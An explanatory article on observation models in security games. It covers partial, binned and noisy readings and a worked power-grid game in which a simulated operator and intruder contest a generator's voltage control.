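# What attackers and defenders can observe in security games: partial, binned and noisy observation models

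## What an observation model is and what it assumes about a player

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few resources to protect everything, and an attacker, who looks for what is left unprotected. Security agencies have used such models to place checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, assign air marshals to flights and plan US Coast Guard patrols (Xu, 2016, *The Mysteries of Security Games*). In other security games, which concern computer networks and power grids, the defender is usually the operator of a control system and the attacker is someone who has broken into it.

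The definition of a security game must include what each player can do, what each player wants and what each player can see. The observation model defines what each player can see. It maps the true state of the system to the readings a player receives, including any gaps, rounding and errors. Choosing an observation model means making a claim about what a real operator or intruder could find out.

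### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

In the basic security game, the defender assigns guards to targets and the attacker picks one target to attack. Each player then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) assumes that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if that target is attacked.

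Suppose one guard has two gates to watch. A break-in is worth 3 to the attacker at the main gate and 1 at the side gate, while an attack on a guarded gate yields nothing. If the guard always stands at the main gate, the attacker takes the side gate. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. The action drawn from it on a given day is the realised action. If the guard is at the main gate three quarters of the time, the attacker's expected payoff is 3/4 at either gate, so neither is a better target. The attacker's best mixed strategy is to try the main gate one time in four. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

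The gate game is zero-sum if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. The value of the game is then the expected payoff at equilibrium, which is 3/4 for the attacker and −3/4 for the defender. Xu gives the example of fare inspection on a metro, where the inspector gains the evader's fine and loses the price of the unpaid ticket. In a general-sum game, the two payoffs need not sum to zero. A terrorist group may value a target for its propaganda value or avoid one because the attack is expensive, but these considerations may matter little to the defender.

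In the gate game, neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, observes it and picks the best response. For example, airport police might adopt a randomised checkpoint schedule, which an attacker studies for weeks before acting. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it. Security work usually uses the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

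Commitment can be worth a good deal. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small general-sum game in which the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader's payoff comes first in each cell. When both players move at once, a is better than b for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects a and plays c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can visibly commit to a fair coin toss between a and b, the follower is indifferent between c and d and plays d, and the leader averages 2.5. Commitment gives the leader no such advantage in the two-gate game, because the Nash and Stackelberg solutions of a finite two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs. An attacker who learns that the guard spends three quarters of the time at the main gate still expects only 3/4.

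### Games in which the system changes

The gate game is over after one move. A power grid or a computer network keeps changing while the players act on it, and each of them sees only part of what is going on. The standard model for this is the partially observable stochastic game. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by its parts, which for one defender and one attacker are these:

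- a set of states, where a state s is a full description of the system at one moment, and a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_D, a_A), which give the chance that the system moves from s to s′ when the defender does a_D and the attacker does a_A;
- for each player, a set of possible observations and the probability of each;
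- for each player, a reward that depends on the state and the actions.

At every step the players act simultaneously, and each receives a reward and an observation. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) models an attack on a company network this way. The state covers the configuration, vulnerabilities and compromise status of every device, and the attacker and defender each have their own observation rule.

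The observation model is the fourth item on the list. Following *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2020), we can write it as O(o | s), the probability that a player sees o when the true state is s. For each state, these probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. The defender and attacker have separate functions, O_D and O_A. In some versions, the observation also depends on the players' latest actions, and the notation O(o | s) still works if s includes a record of those actions.

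### Three ways to degrade one voltage reading

A player who sees the state perfectly has O(o | s) = 1 when o equals s and 0 otherwise. Real readings fall short of this. In *Cyber-Physical Security*, which models a power-grid operator facing an intruder, Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013) note that observations may be incomplete, binned or noisy. Suppose a state has two voltages, 0.982 at the customers and 1.037 at a generator, expressed as fractions of the normal level.

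The first degradation drops a coordinate from the observation. If the operator receives no reading from the generator, then o is the customer voltage alone, and O(0.982 | s) = 1. The operator cannot distinguish between states with a customer voltage of 0.982, whether the generator voltage is 1.037 or 1.2.

Binning replaces the number with a range. Suppose the operator's screen shows "low" below 0.95, "normal" from 0.95 to 1.05 and "high" above that. The generator's 1.037 appears as "normal" with probability 1, and so would 0.96, so a slow climb from 0.96 to 1.04 would leave the display unchanged. Binning, like dropping a coordinate, is a many-to-one map from states to observations. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) treats both as a grouping of states that a player cannot tell apart. If all states fall into one group, the player is "blind".

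A noisy observation differs from the true value by a random error. Suppose the true value in state s is 1.037, and the meter is right half the time, reads 0.02 too high a quarter of the time and reads 0.02 too low a quarter of the time. Then O(1.037 | s) = 1/2, while 1.017 and 1.057 each have probability 1/4. The operator gets a precise-looking number but cannot be sure which state produced it. Noise can also come from other activity in the system. In the network game of *CSLE* (2026), a software platform for automated security management, ordinary users are not players. Their traffic enters only through the observation function, as noise in what both the attacker and the defender observe.

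The degradations can combine. If the noisy meter feeds the binned display, the operator sees "high" a quarter of the time, although the true voltage is inside the normal band. A degradation computed from the observation alone, by binning or added randomness, is called a garbling. Control engineers' equations often already include the whole chain of degradations. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) models the sensor readings as y = Cx + v, where x is the physical state, the matrix C determines which variables or combinations of them the sensors measure, and v is measurement noise. A detector then compares the readings with a prediction and raises an alarm when the discrepancy passes a threshold, which sorts the discrepancy into two bins.

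Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar (2012), in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games*, contrast "partial but correct" information, where a player sees some of the variables exactly, with "complete but uncertain" information, where a player sees all of them but any may be wrong. They prove that games of either kind can be translated into the other in polynomial time. Intuitively, a noisy reading can be added to the state as a new variable, which is the only one the player sees and which the player sees exactly. The same formalism and algorithms therefore work for both kinds. The modeller still has to choose the kind that fits the plant, since a missing sensor is different from an inaccurate one.

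### Beliefs

A player who cannot see the state can still reason about it. A belief is a player's probability distribution over what it cannot see, given its observations so far, and Bayes' rule updates it. Suppose an operator puts the chance that an intruder controls a certain device at 10%. The alarm on that device sounds with probability 0.8 if the intruder is there and 0.1 if not. It sounds. The new belief is

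0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

If the alarm had stayed silent, the belief would have dropped to about 2%. The figures 0.8 and 0.1 are values of O(o | s), so an operator who is wrong about the alarm's accuracy will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

When the state also moves, the player first predicts where it may have gone and then corrects the prediction with the new reading. For a single decision-maker taking action a, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the rule as

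b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where b is the old belief and b′ the new one. (They let O depend on the action as well.) A belief computed this way holds everything in the player's history that bears on the current state, so the player can forget the rest.

With an opponent, the transition probabilities also depend on the attacker's action, which the defender may not see, so the defender cannot predict the next state without assuming something about how the attacker behaves. The players also hold different beliefs, since each has received different readings. Bernstein and colleagues therefore widen the definition of belief for games, so that it covers the state and the other player's plan together.

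### Four things a player may not know

The update rule draws on several kinds of knowledge, including the physical state, the opponent's past actions, the opponent's strategy, and the rules and parameters of the game. A modeller can decide separately whether a player has each one. Giving a player any of them is a capability assumption, a claim built into the model about what a player can see, know, remember or do. Backhaus and colleagues call the content of their observation sets, the lists of variables each player receives readings of, "an assumption about the capabilities of the players".

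O(o | s) most directly describes what a player knows about the physical state, and the attacker and defender often know different parts of it. In *CyGym*, a network simulator (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), the defender knows how each device is configured but must run checks to discover which ones an intruder has taken over. The attacker knows which devices it holds but must scout for their configurations.

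A player who observes the state may not know the opponent's past actions. For example, a player might see the voltage perfectly and still not know whether the opponent or demand changed it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, notes that an observation may or may not include the other players' actions. Chatterjee and colleagues also distinguish an opponent who sees the true state and the controller's moves from one who also sees the faulty readings on which the controller acted, and who therefore knows when the controller is mistaken.

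A strategy is the plan behind a player's actions. An attacker who watches patrols for long enough can learn how often each gate has a guard. Xu notes that the attacker still can't learn where the guard will be today, because the defender hasn't yet made that random draw. In the gate game, knowing the probabilities gained the attacker nothing, but an attacker who could see the guard before striking would always get at least 1 by going to whichever gate was unguarded. If the defender uses plainclothes officers, the attacker may not learn even the probabilities. In the game that Ramasubramanian and colleagues define, the attacker has its own observations and knows the policy to which the defender has committed, while the defender has only its own observations.

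A player who cannot observe the opponent's strategy has to assume one. The assumption can come from Nash equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be a best response to the other, or from level-k reasoning, which is less demanding. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) defines a level-0 player as one who follows a rule that the modeller fixes in advance, and a level-k player as one who responds optimally to an opponent it assumes is at level k−1. In the cyber-defence game in *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), the attacker is a level-0 program that learns from its own payoffs without modelling the defender, and a level-1 defender responds optimally to that program.

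The last kind of knowledge concerns the game itself: the payoffs, the transition probabilities, the observation functions and the available actions. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has a complete and correct model of how the world works, which is a strong assumption for an intruder new to the network. How much of this knowledge a player needs depends on the solution concept. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that in a Stackelberg game the attacker can ignore the defender's payoffs, because it only has to respond to the strategy the defender has committed to, while the defender must know the attacker's payoffs to choose that strategy well. In a simultaneous game the attacker must know the defender's payoffs too, and they consider this assumption much harder to justify in practice. In *CyGym*, both players know the distribution from which the attacker's exploits are drawn,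 but only the attacker knows which zero-days (previously undisclosed exploits) it holds.

An observation model does not determine what a player can do. Teixeira and colleagues separately specify an attacker's knowledge of a control system's model, its "disclosure" resources for reading the system's data channels, and its "disruption" resources for interfering with the system. An eavesdropper has only disclosure resources, so it cannot interfere with the system. A denial-of-service attack, which cuts off data the controller needs, requires no knowledge of the system. A replay attack records genuine sensor readings and later feeds them to the controller in place of the current ones, so it needs both disclosure and disruption resources but no model of the system.

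Some actions let a player observe more. The attacker in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) starts with a view of one host and can use a discovery action to add newly found machines to what it observes. The modeller must then justify assuming that the attacker can take this action and that it returns what the observation function specifies. A defender's view can be even more limited. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a study of automated network defence, the defender receives delayed and partial alerts about the consequences of a compromise and never sees the attacker's internal state or plan, even in training.

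## A power-grid game between an operator and an intruder

Backhaus and colleagues wanted a way to predict what happens after an intruder breaks into a power grid's controls, so that engineers could design more resilient grids. In their game, published in *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* in 2013, the operator and the intruder are both human. They affect each other through the grid and its control system, which carries readings to the operator and commands back to the equipment. Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, a heavily overlapping team, had already set out the circuit and most of the rules in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (2012), for a defender who knows that an attacker is present.

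### The circuit and its controls

The circuit has three nodes in a row. Node 1 is a substation with a transformer, node 2 represents all the customers along the line, and node 3 is a fairly large generator, such as a diesel engine. V_i is the voltage at node i as a fraction of the normal level. The customers draw real power p2, which does useful work, and reactive power q2, which flows back and forth without doing work but still affects the voltage. The generator supplies real power p3 and reactive power q3.

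Both teams use a linear approximation to the equations for alternating current:

V2 = V1 − (r1 P1 + x1 Q1)
V3 = V2 − (r2 P2 + x2 Q2)

P1 and Q1 are the real and reactive power flowing from node 1 to node 2, and P2 and Q2 are the flows from node 2 to node 3. The generator sends power back towards the customers, so P2 = −p3 and Q2 = −q3, which leaves P1 = p2 − p3 and Q1 = q2 − q3. Every resistance r and reactance x equals 0.03. Substituting these values gives

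V2 = V1 − 0.03 (p2 + q2 − p3 − q3)
V3 = V2 + 0.03 (p3 + q3)

One extra unit of q3 therefore raises V2 by 0.03 and V3 by 0.06.

Each step of the game lasts one minute. Demand p2 varies at random within a narrow band, q2 is always half of p2, and p3 stays constant. An operator would normally control both V1, through the transformer, and q3, but in the game the attacker has taken over q3. The defender can raise or lower V1 by 0.02 or leave it unchanged, within limits of 0.90 and 1.10. The attacker sets q3 to one of eleven equally spaced values between −p3,max and p3,max, where p3,max is the generator's capacity. The attacker can therefore cross its whole range in one minute, while the defender needs ten.

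The attacker wants to push the customers' voltage far enough from normal to damage or disrupt their equipment. Its reward is

R_A = Θ(V2 − 1.05) + Θ(0.95 − V2),

where Θ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one, so it earns 1 for each minute that V2 spends outside the band from 0.95 to 1.05. The defender wants both V2 and V3 close to 1:

R_D = −((V2 − 1)/0.05)² − ((V3 − 1)/0.05)²

The defender loses 1 for a deviation of 0.05 at either node and 4 for a deviation of 0.10. The game is general-sum because small deviations at node 2 and any deviation at node 3 hurt the defender but give the attacker no payoff.

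### What each player sees and remembers

The observation sets are Ω_D = [V1, V2, V3, P1, Q1] for the defender and Ω_A = [V2, V3, p3, q3] for the attacker.

| Variable | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Substation voltage V1 | sees it | does not |
| Customer voltage V2 | sees it | sees it |
| Generator voltage V3 | sees it | sees it |
| Flows out of the substation, P1 and Q1 | sees them | does not |
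| Generator output, p3 and q3 | does not | sees it |
| Customer demand, p2 and q2 | does not | does not |

Backhaus and colleagues give a reason for each list. The defender runs the control system and so sees most of the circuit, but has lost the readings from the compromised generator. The attacker sees what is available at node 3. Its list also includes V2 because a sophisticated attacker could estimate V2 from its other readings, and the second circuit equation does give V2 = V3 − 0.03 (p3 + q3). (The defender could use the same equation to work out the generator's output, so leaving q3 off its list hides less than it seems to.)

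In the 2012 version, each player sees the exact values of the variables on its list. The 2013 version allows for binned and noisy readings but doesn't specify bin widths or an error distribution.

Each player also remembers its own last move and a single number that summarises the past. The defender's number is meant to show whether someone is manipulating the generator. If nobody is, V3 should rise when the defender raises V1 and fall when the defender lowers it. Each minute scores +1 if the two voltages move in the same direction, −1 if they move in opposite directions and 0 if the defender leaves V1 alone. Lee and colleagues average the scores over a fixed number of recent steps, and Backhaus and colleagues let old scores fade:

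M_D(i) = (1 − 1/n) M_D(i−1) + sign(ΔV1) · sign(ΔV3)

A larger n gives a longer memory. They describe M_D as approaching 1 when the attacker is weak and −1 when a strong attacker keeps driving the voltages apart. (The formula as printed would run to n and −n, and needs a factor of 1/n on the new score to give the range they describe.)

The attacker's number tracks V1, which Lee and colleagues consider perhaps the most important thing it cannot see, because V1 reveals how vulnerable the defender is. The attacker knows how far it has just moved q3 and compares the change it expects in V3 with the change it observes. An unexplained rise of 0.02 suggests that the defender has raised V1 by one step:

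M_A(i) = (1 − 1/n) M_A(i−1) + sign(floor((ΔV3 − 0.03 Δq3) / 0.02))

This estimate is crude. According to the circuit equations, a unit of q3 moves V3 by 0.06, not 0.03. The floor function also rounds even the smallest unexplained dip down to −1, so a slight rise in demand looks to the attacker like a move by the defender.

Neither player holds Bayesian beliefs. Lee and colleagues leave them out because each player would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the computation would soon become unmanageable.

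### How the authors solve the game

Lee and Wolpert had introduced the underlying formalism, the semi network-form game, in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*. It starts from a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node is a random variable and arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In an ordinary Bayes net, every node has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes pointing to it. In a semi network-form game, the modeller leaves the distributions at the players' decision nodes blank, gives each player a payoff function and uses a solution concept to fill them in. The observation model consists of the nodes between the true state and each player's memory. For a game that lasts many minutes, the authors copy the net for each minute and join the copies through the state, the memories and the last moves.

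A defender who chooses one of three moves each minute has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible sequences of moves in a 100-minute game. The authors doubt that any human considers them all. Instead, each player chooses a single policy at the start and follows it throughout. A policy is a rule that determines the player's move from the contents of its memory.

Level-k reasoning determines which policy each player chooses. The level-0 attacker's rule never changes, so the level-1 defender can treat it as part of the environment. Finding the best response is then a problem for one learner, which reinforcement learning can solve by trial and error over many simulated games. Lee and colleagues used a standard algorithm with a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each move. Backhaus and colleagues switched to an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in partially observable problems,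 though only to a local optimum.

### Drift and strike

The level-0 defender is an operator who does not consider sabotage. Each minute it moves V1 to bring the average of V2 and V3 as close as possible to 1. The level-0 attacker exploits this habit with a policy called "drift-and-strike". Each minute, it raises q3 by one setting if V2 is below 1 and lowers it by one setting if V2 is above 1. It also calculates every minute how far from 1 it could push V2 with a single jump, and it makes the jump once that distance exceeds 0.07.

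The circuit equations show how this works. Suppose that demand stays at 1.4, the generator supplies p3 = 1 and its capacity is also 1, so that each setting of q3 is 0.2 from the next. If both players follow their level-0 rules, the game runs like this:

| | V1 | q3 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.02 | 0 | 0.987 | 1.017 |
| After five minutes of drift | 0.98 | 1 | 0.977 | 1.037 |
| Strike | 0.98 | −1 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
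| The same strike if V1 had stayed at 1.02 | 1.02 | −1 | 0.957 | 0.957 |

The rising q3 pushes both voltages up, and the defender lowers V1 by two steps to compensate. The attacker then reverses q3 in one move, and V2 falls well below 0.95. It stays there for two minutes because the defender can raise V1 by only 0.02 at a time. Without the defender's two corrections, the same strike would have left V2 inside the permitted band. The attacker would not have attempted it, because the value it calculates would never have reached 0.07.

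The defender's memory statistic, M_D, does not reveal this attack. Each step of drift raises V3 by 0.012, but the defender lowers it by 0.02, so V1 and V3 fall together and the score is +1. V1 does not move during the strike, so the score is 0, and it returns to +1 during the recovery. M_D detects violent swings of the generator, but at this capacity a patient attacker never makes it negative.

In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, the level-1 defender, trained against this attacker, learns to hold V1 at 1.02 when the generator has a middling capacity, rather than adjusting it to follow the voltage. V2 then hovers around 1, and the attacker, which chooses its drift direction from V2, keeps reversing. With q3 at 0.4 in the example above, holding V1 at 1.02 gives the defender a reward of −0.67 for that minute, worse than the −0.35 it would get by lowering V1 to 1.00. But the level-0 defender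 loses 5.5 in the minute of the strike.

Backhaus and colleagues also note that a defender who leaves V1 alone adds nothing to M_D and so learns nothing about whether an attacker is present. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) treats probing for an attacker as a defence in its own right. The operator of many small generators adds pseudorandom disturbances to their power settings to find out which generators an attacker has compromised, and chooses the size and timing of the disturbances as part of its strategy.

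### Attackers and defenders who think further ahead

Lee and colleagues trained players up to level 2 and simulated several pairings over 100 steps, with generator capacities from 0.2 to 1.8. When both players are at level 0, the attacker fails at capacities below 0.8 because its strikes never reach the threshold. Between 0.8 and 1.4, it can push the voltage below the lower limit but not above the upper one. From 1.6, it can break both limits, and the voltage swings almost periodically. A level-1 defender does much better against the same level-0 attacker. At capacities of 1.6 and above, the defender's behaviour becomes complicated, but it still seems to anticipate the voltage drift and sometimes reverses it halfway.

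The level-1 attacker, trained against the level-0 defender, learns to switch q3 between its extremes in time with the defender's corrections, so that both players push the voltage the same way. At a capacity of 0.7, the attacker alone can move V2 by only about 0.04, and the defender's mistimed corrections add another 0.02. When the two players' timing no longer matches, the attacker delays a move until it does.

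Matching this attacker against the level-1 defender tests how well each copes with an opponent it did not train against. The defender mostly ignores the oscillation, and V2 generally stays within its limits while V3 strays well outside. At medium capacities, the attacker gets much less reward than it did against the level-0 defender, but the defender's reward hardly improves because it also depends on V3. The level-2 defender, which did train against the oscillating attacker, does better at every capacity. It moves V1 very little when the generator is small, and when the generator is larger, it damps the swings by moving V1 out of phase with the attacker. Training the attacker to level 2 brings no visible gain over level 1, and the paper suggests that the attacker's policy may be close to a fixed point.

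In the model behind these results, the players understand the circuit correctly but often misjudge each other. Lee and colleagues think the model suits a short encounter in unfamiliar conditions. They doubt that it is appropriate for players who have met before, because experience should correct those misjudgments.

### An attacker who may not be there

A real operator usually does not know that an attack is under way. Backhaus and colleagues therefore added a random draw at the start of each game. With probability p an attacker is present for the whole game, and otherwise q3 never changes. The defender does not see the result of the draw, so it needs a policy that works in both cases.

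They compared a defender trained with p = 0, which had never faced an attacker, with one trained with p = 0.5. No attacker was present for the first 50 minutes of the test, and the two defenders behaved similarly. When an attacker then appeared, the first defender followed the drift and suffered the strikes. The second kept V1 roughly steady and V2 within its permitted band. V3 left its band, but for much shorter periods than under the first defender.

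The authors then trained seven defenders, with values of p from 0.01 to 1, and tested each at all seven values. The defenders trained with p below 0.10 did badly. Performance improved and levelled off from p = 0.20, whatever the probability in the test. The authors attribute the poor results to the training method. If attacks are rare, the learner seldom visits the states that an attack produces, so it estimates the value of its moves there poorly. For those states the authors substituted the level-0 defender's policy, which is the voltage-chasing habit that the attacker exploits. The poor results below 0.10 are therefore weak evidence about whether an operator who rationally expects few attacks would be easy to fool.

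They trained all their later defenders with p = 0.20, twenty times the 1% attack probability in the design calculation that follows.

### Is the generator worth having?

The 2013 game was meant to help a grid designer who wants the generator's energy but not the damage a compromised generator can do. Backhaus and colleagues trained defenders for many combinations of peak demand p2,max and generator capacity p3,max, and calculated each defender's average reward for an attack probability of 1%. The reward drops quickly once p3,max exceeds 1.5 or p2,max exceeds 1.9. At capacities below 1.5, it falls roughly linearly as capacity increases, by about 0.006 per minute for each extra megawatt.

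To turn this into money, they count a deviation of 0.05 at one node as one "power quality event", with larger and smaller deviations scaled by the square of their size. They take $300 as the cost of one event to one sensitive customer and assume that the circuit has one such customer. The cost of each extra megawatt is then

0.006 × $300 × 60 minutes = $108 per hour.

A megawatt of generation produces about $80 worth of energy in an hour, so on these figures the extra capacity does more harm than good. By the same arithmetic, the break-even cost of an event is about $222. The paper plots this break-even cost against peak demand and proposes that planners could use such a chart, with a more realistic grid model, to decide where to allow new generators.

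The comparison is sensitive to its inputs. According to the paper, there is no obvious proxy for the cost of poor power quality, which depends on a few sensitive customers and varies with place and time. If a circuit's sensitive customer lost $200 per event instead of $300, the comparison would favour the generator.

### What the game leaves untested

Backhaus and colleagues call the contents of Ω_D, and to some extent of Ω_A, potential design variables. For example, they say that removing V3 from the defender's readings would change its decisions and therefore the outcome. However, they keep both observation sets fixed and vary only the design parameters p2,max and p3,max.

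The defender in their example would lose its attack detector as well as its reading of V3, because its memory statistic compares V1 with V3. It would still be penalized for every deviation at node 3. The level-0 attacker needs only V2, its own setting of q3 and knowledge of the circuit to follow its rule, so removing V3 and p3 from Ω_A while keeping V2 would leave every 2013 result unchanged. Measuring the value of the attacker's observations would require an attacker that adapts to them, but the 2013 results cover only a level-1 defender against a level-0 attacker.

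The circuit is also much simpler than a transmission grid, which has loops and many points of entry, and where the authors expect more complex effects. They report that the physical size of a grid adds little to the computation, but that the computation grows exponentially with the number of players and observations. One remedy they were exploring relies on the fact that a human can watch only a few monitors at once. It would require a model of how an operator chooses what to look at.

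No human played either version of the game. Lee and colleagues call their predictions promising because they match expectations of how a real cyber battle would unfold, but that match is weak support. They proposed an online version for students, researchers and power engineers, which would provide data to estimate each player's level and test the model against alternatives. Human data would not remove every assumption, however. Aref and colleagues use the same pairing of levels in cloud defence and have recorded human play, but they state that the levels are an assumption about who is more sophisticated and do not claim that the recorded actions are level-1 play.

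### Studies that did vary the observations

The team had come closest to such a test in its earlier work on aircraft, though the pilots there had no adversary. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, Lee and Wolpert simulated two aircraft on a collision course and varied the noise in the pilots' observations and in the sensors of the automatic warning system, averaging the results of 1,800 encounters for each setting. The aircraft came closer together as either kind of noise increased, and the distance between them shrank faster with noise in the pilots' observations.

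The method continued to be used in transport. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) reviews its main uses up to that point, which were airspace with 180 piloted aircraft and roads with 50 human drivers. Yildiz also co-wrote the 2013 grid paper. The road model was later compared with real traffic data. The pilots' observation space grew a great deal, but only because aircraft in the newer model could also climb and descend.

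*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) studies how small changes in what players observe affect their equilibrium payoffs, and shows that more information can lower a player's payoff. In the 2013 grid game, an extra reading could hurt the defender only through imperfect training. The attacker never reacts to what the defender can see, so the defender could always ignore the reading and do no worse.

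Other researchers have varied what a power-grid operator measures when there is no attacker. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (2024) compares voltage controllers trained with three increasingly complete sets of measurements on networks of 33 and 118 nodes. More measurements reduced power losses and voltage violations in all but three comparisons. Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues wrote in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022) that very few studies of grid attacks consider how little an attacker may be able to sense.

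Some security games outside the power grid vary what a player can observe or let a player choose it. In *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018), the operator of a city's traffic lights sets the sensitivity of each attack detector before the attacker moves. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) varies how much the attacker learns about where the defender has placed protection.

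Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, go furthest and make the defender's observation set its only choice. Attackers try to reach flags on a map while defenders try to intercept them. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, such as heading for the nearest attacker, but a central planner decides which part of the map each of them can see. The attackers see everything and choose among three rules. On street maps with two attackers and two defenders, chosen restrictions cut the average number of captures compared with full visibility:

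| Defenders' rule | Map | Full visibility | Chosen restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 points | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 points | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags | 200 points | 1.40 | 0.65 |

These figures are averages over ten starting positions. Results varied widely, and for some positions the planner found no improvement. Restrictions chosen at random did about as well as full visibility or somewhat worse. The gains depend on the defenders being unable to change their rule. In a smaller test on a 12-point grid, two of the restrictions worked by exploiting a flaw in that rule. A defender who sees no attacker stands still, so the planner hid the attacker when standing still was the right move.

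## Missing variables and coarse bins

Removing a variable from a player's observation set does not hide it if the player can calculate it from the remaining readings. In the grid game of Backhaus and colleagues, the defender gets no reading of the generator's output, but an operator who knows the circuit can calculate it in at least two ways. Hiding the output would also require removing or coarsening several other readings.

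### Calculating a variable that is not on the list

Assume that the operator knows the line constants, that the generator supplies p3 = 1 and that reactive demand q2 is half of real demand p2, as in the version by Lee and colleagues. The second circuit equation then gives

V3 − V2 = 0.03 p3 + 0.03 q3, so q3 = (V3 − V2)/0.03 − 1.

In the drift-and-strike example, V2 starts at 0.987 and V3 at 1.017, so q3 = 0. After five minutes of drift, V2 is 0.977 and V3 is 1.037, so q3 = 1. This subtraction reveals the attacker's setting every minute, while the defender's memory statistic never turns negative during the same attack.

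If a designer removed V3 from the defender's readings, as Backhaus and colleagues suggested, the operator would still have the flows out of the substation. P1 = p2 − p3 reveals the demand, and Q1 = q2 − q3 then reveals the generator's setting:

q3 = 0.5 (P1 + p3) − Q1.

From q3 the operator can also calculate V3, so removing the reading hides neither. (The simulated defenders do not solve circuit equations, so the removal could still change what they do.) Removing more readings hides surprisingly little:

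| Readings the operator keeps | What it can work out about q3 |
|---|---|
| V2 and V3 | the exact value |
| P1 and Q1 | the exact value |
| V1, V2 and P1 | the exact value, because V1 − V2 = 0.03 (P1 + Q1) |
| V1 and V2, with demand between 1.35 and 1.40 | a range 0.075 wide |
| V1 alone | nothing |

The attacker's settings are 0.2 apart when its capacity is 1, so a range of 0.075 is narrow enough to identify the setting. The operator does not need to know p3 in advance, because it can solve for p3 and q3 together from all five readings.

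The attacker can do the same with V1, which is missing from its list. It sees V2, p3 and q3, so its only uncertainty about V1 comes from the demand. A demand band 0.05 wide leaves V1 uncertain by about 0.002, while the transformer's steps are 0.02 apart. Lee and colleagues point out that large enough changes in demand can mask the defender's moves. By this arithmetic, the band would have to be about 0.44 wide before two neighbouring transformer settings could look the same to the attacker.

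An observation set is therefore only part of an assumption about a player's capability. Two players with the same readings can know very different amounts about the grid if only one of them knows the line constants and the usual demand.

### Binning the voltages

Now suppose the display shows only which 0.02-wide bin each voltage falls in, with bin edges at 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and so on. At the start of the example, V2 is between 0.98 and 1.00 and V3 is between 1.00 and 1.02. Their difference could be anything from 0 to 0.04, so q3 could be anything from −1 to 0.33. In general, two such bins determine the difference only to within ±0.02. Dividing by 0.03 gives an uncertainty of about ±0.67 in q3, which ranges only from −1 to 1. Six of the attacker's eleven settings are consistent with the opening display.

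The flow readings must be coarser too, because exact values of P1 and Q1 still reveal q3 exactly. Even if the display binned both flows at a width of 0.2, the binned readings would narrow q3 to a range of only 0.3, which contains at most two settings.

The operator also knows V1, which it sets itself. If V1 is 1.02, demand is between 1.35 and 1.40, and V3 is between 1.00 and 1.02, then q3 is between −0.32 and 0.05, so the only possible settings are −0.2 and 0. An observer who has only the two binned voltages faces the much larger uncertainty of 0.67.

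For that observer, the table shows what happens if V1 stays at 1.02, demand stays at 1.4 and the attacker raises q3 by one setting a minute:

| Minute | True q3 | Bin of V2 | Bin of V3 | Values of q3 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00–1.02 | −1 to 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.02–1.04 | −0.33 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.04–1.06 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.00–1.02 | 1.04–1.06 | −0.33 to 1 |
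| 4 | 0.8 | 1.00–1.02 | 1.06–1.08 | 0.33 to 1 |

Each step of drift moves V2 by 0.006, so V2 can stay in the same bin for three or four readings. V3 moves by 0.012 and changes bin after one or two.

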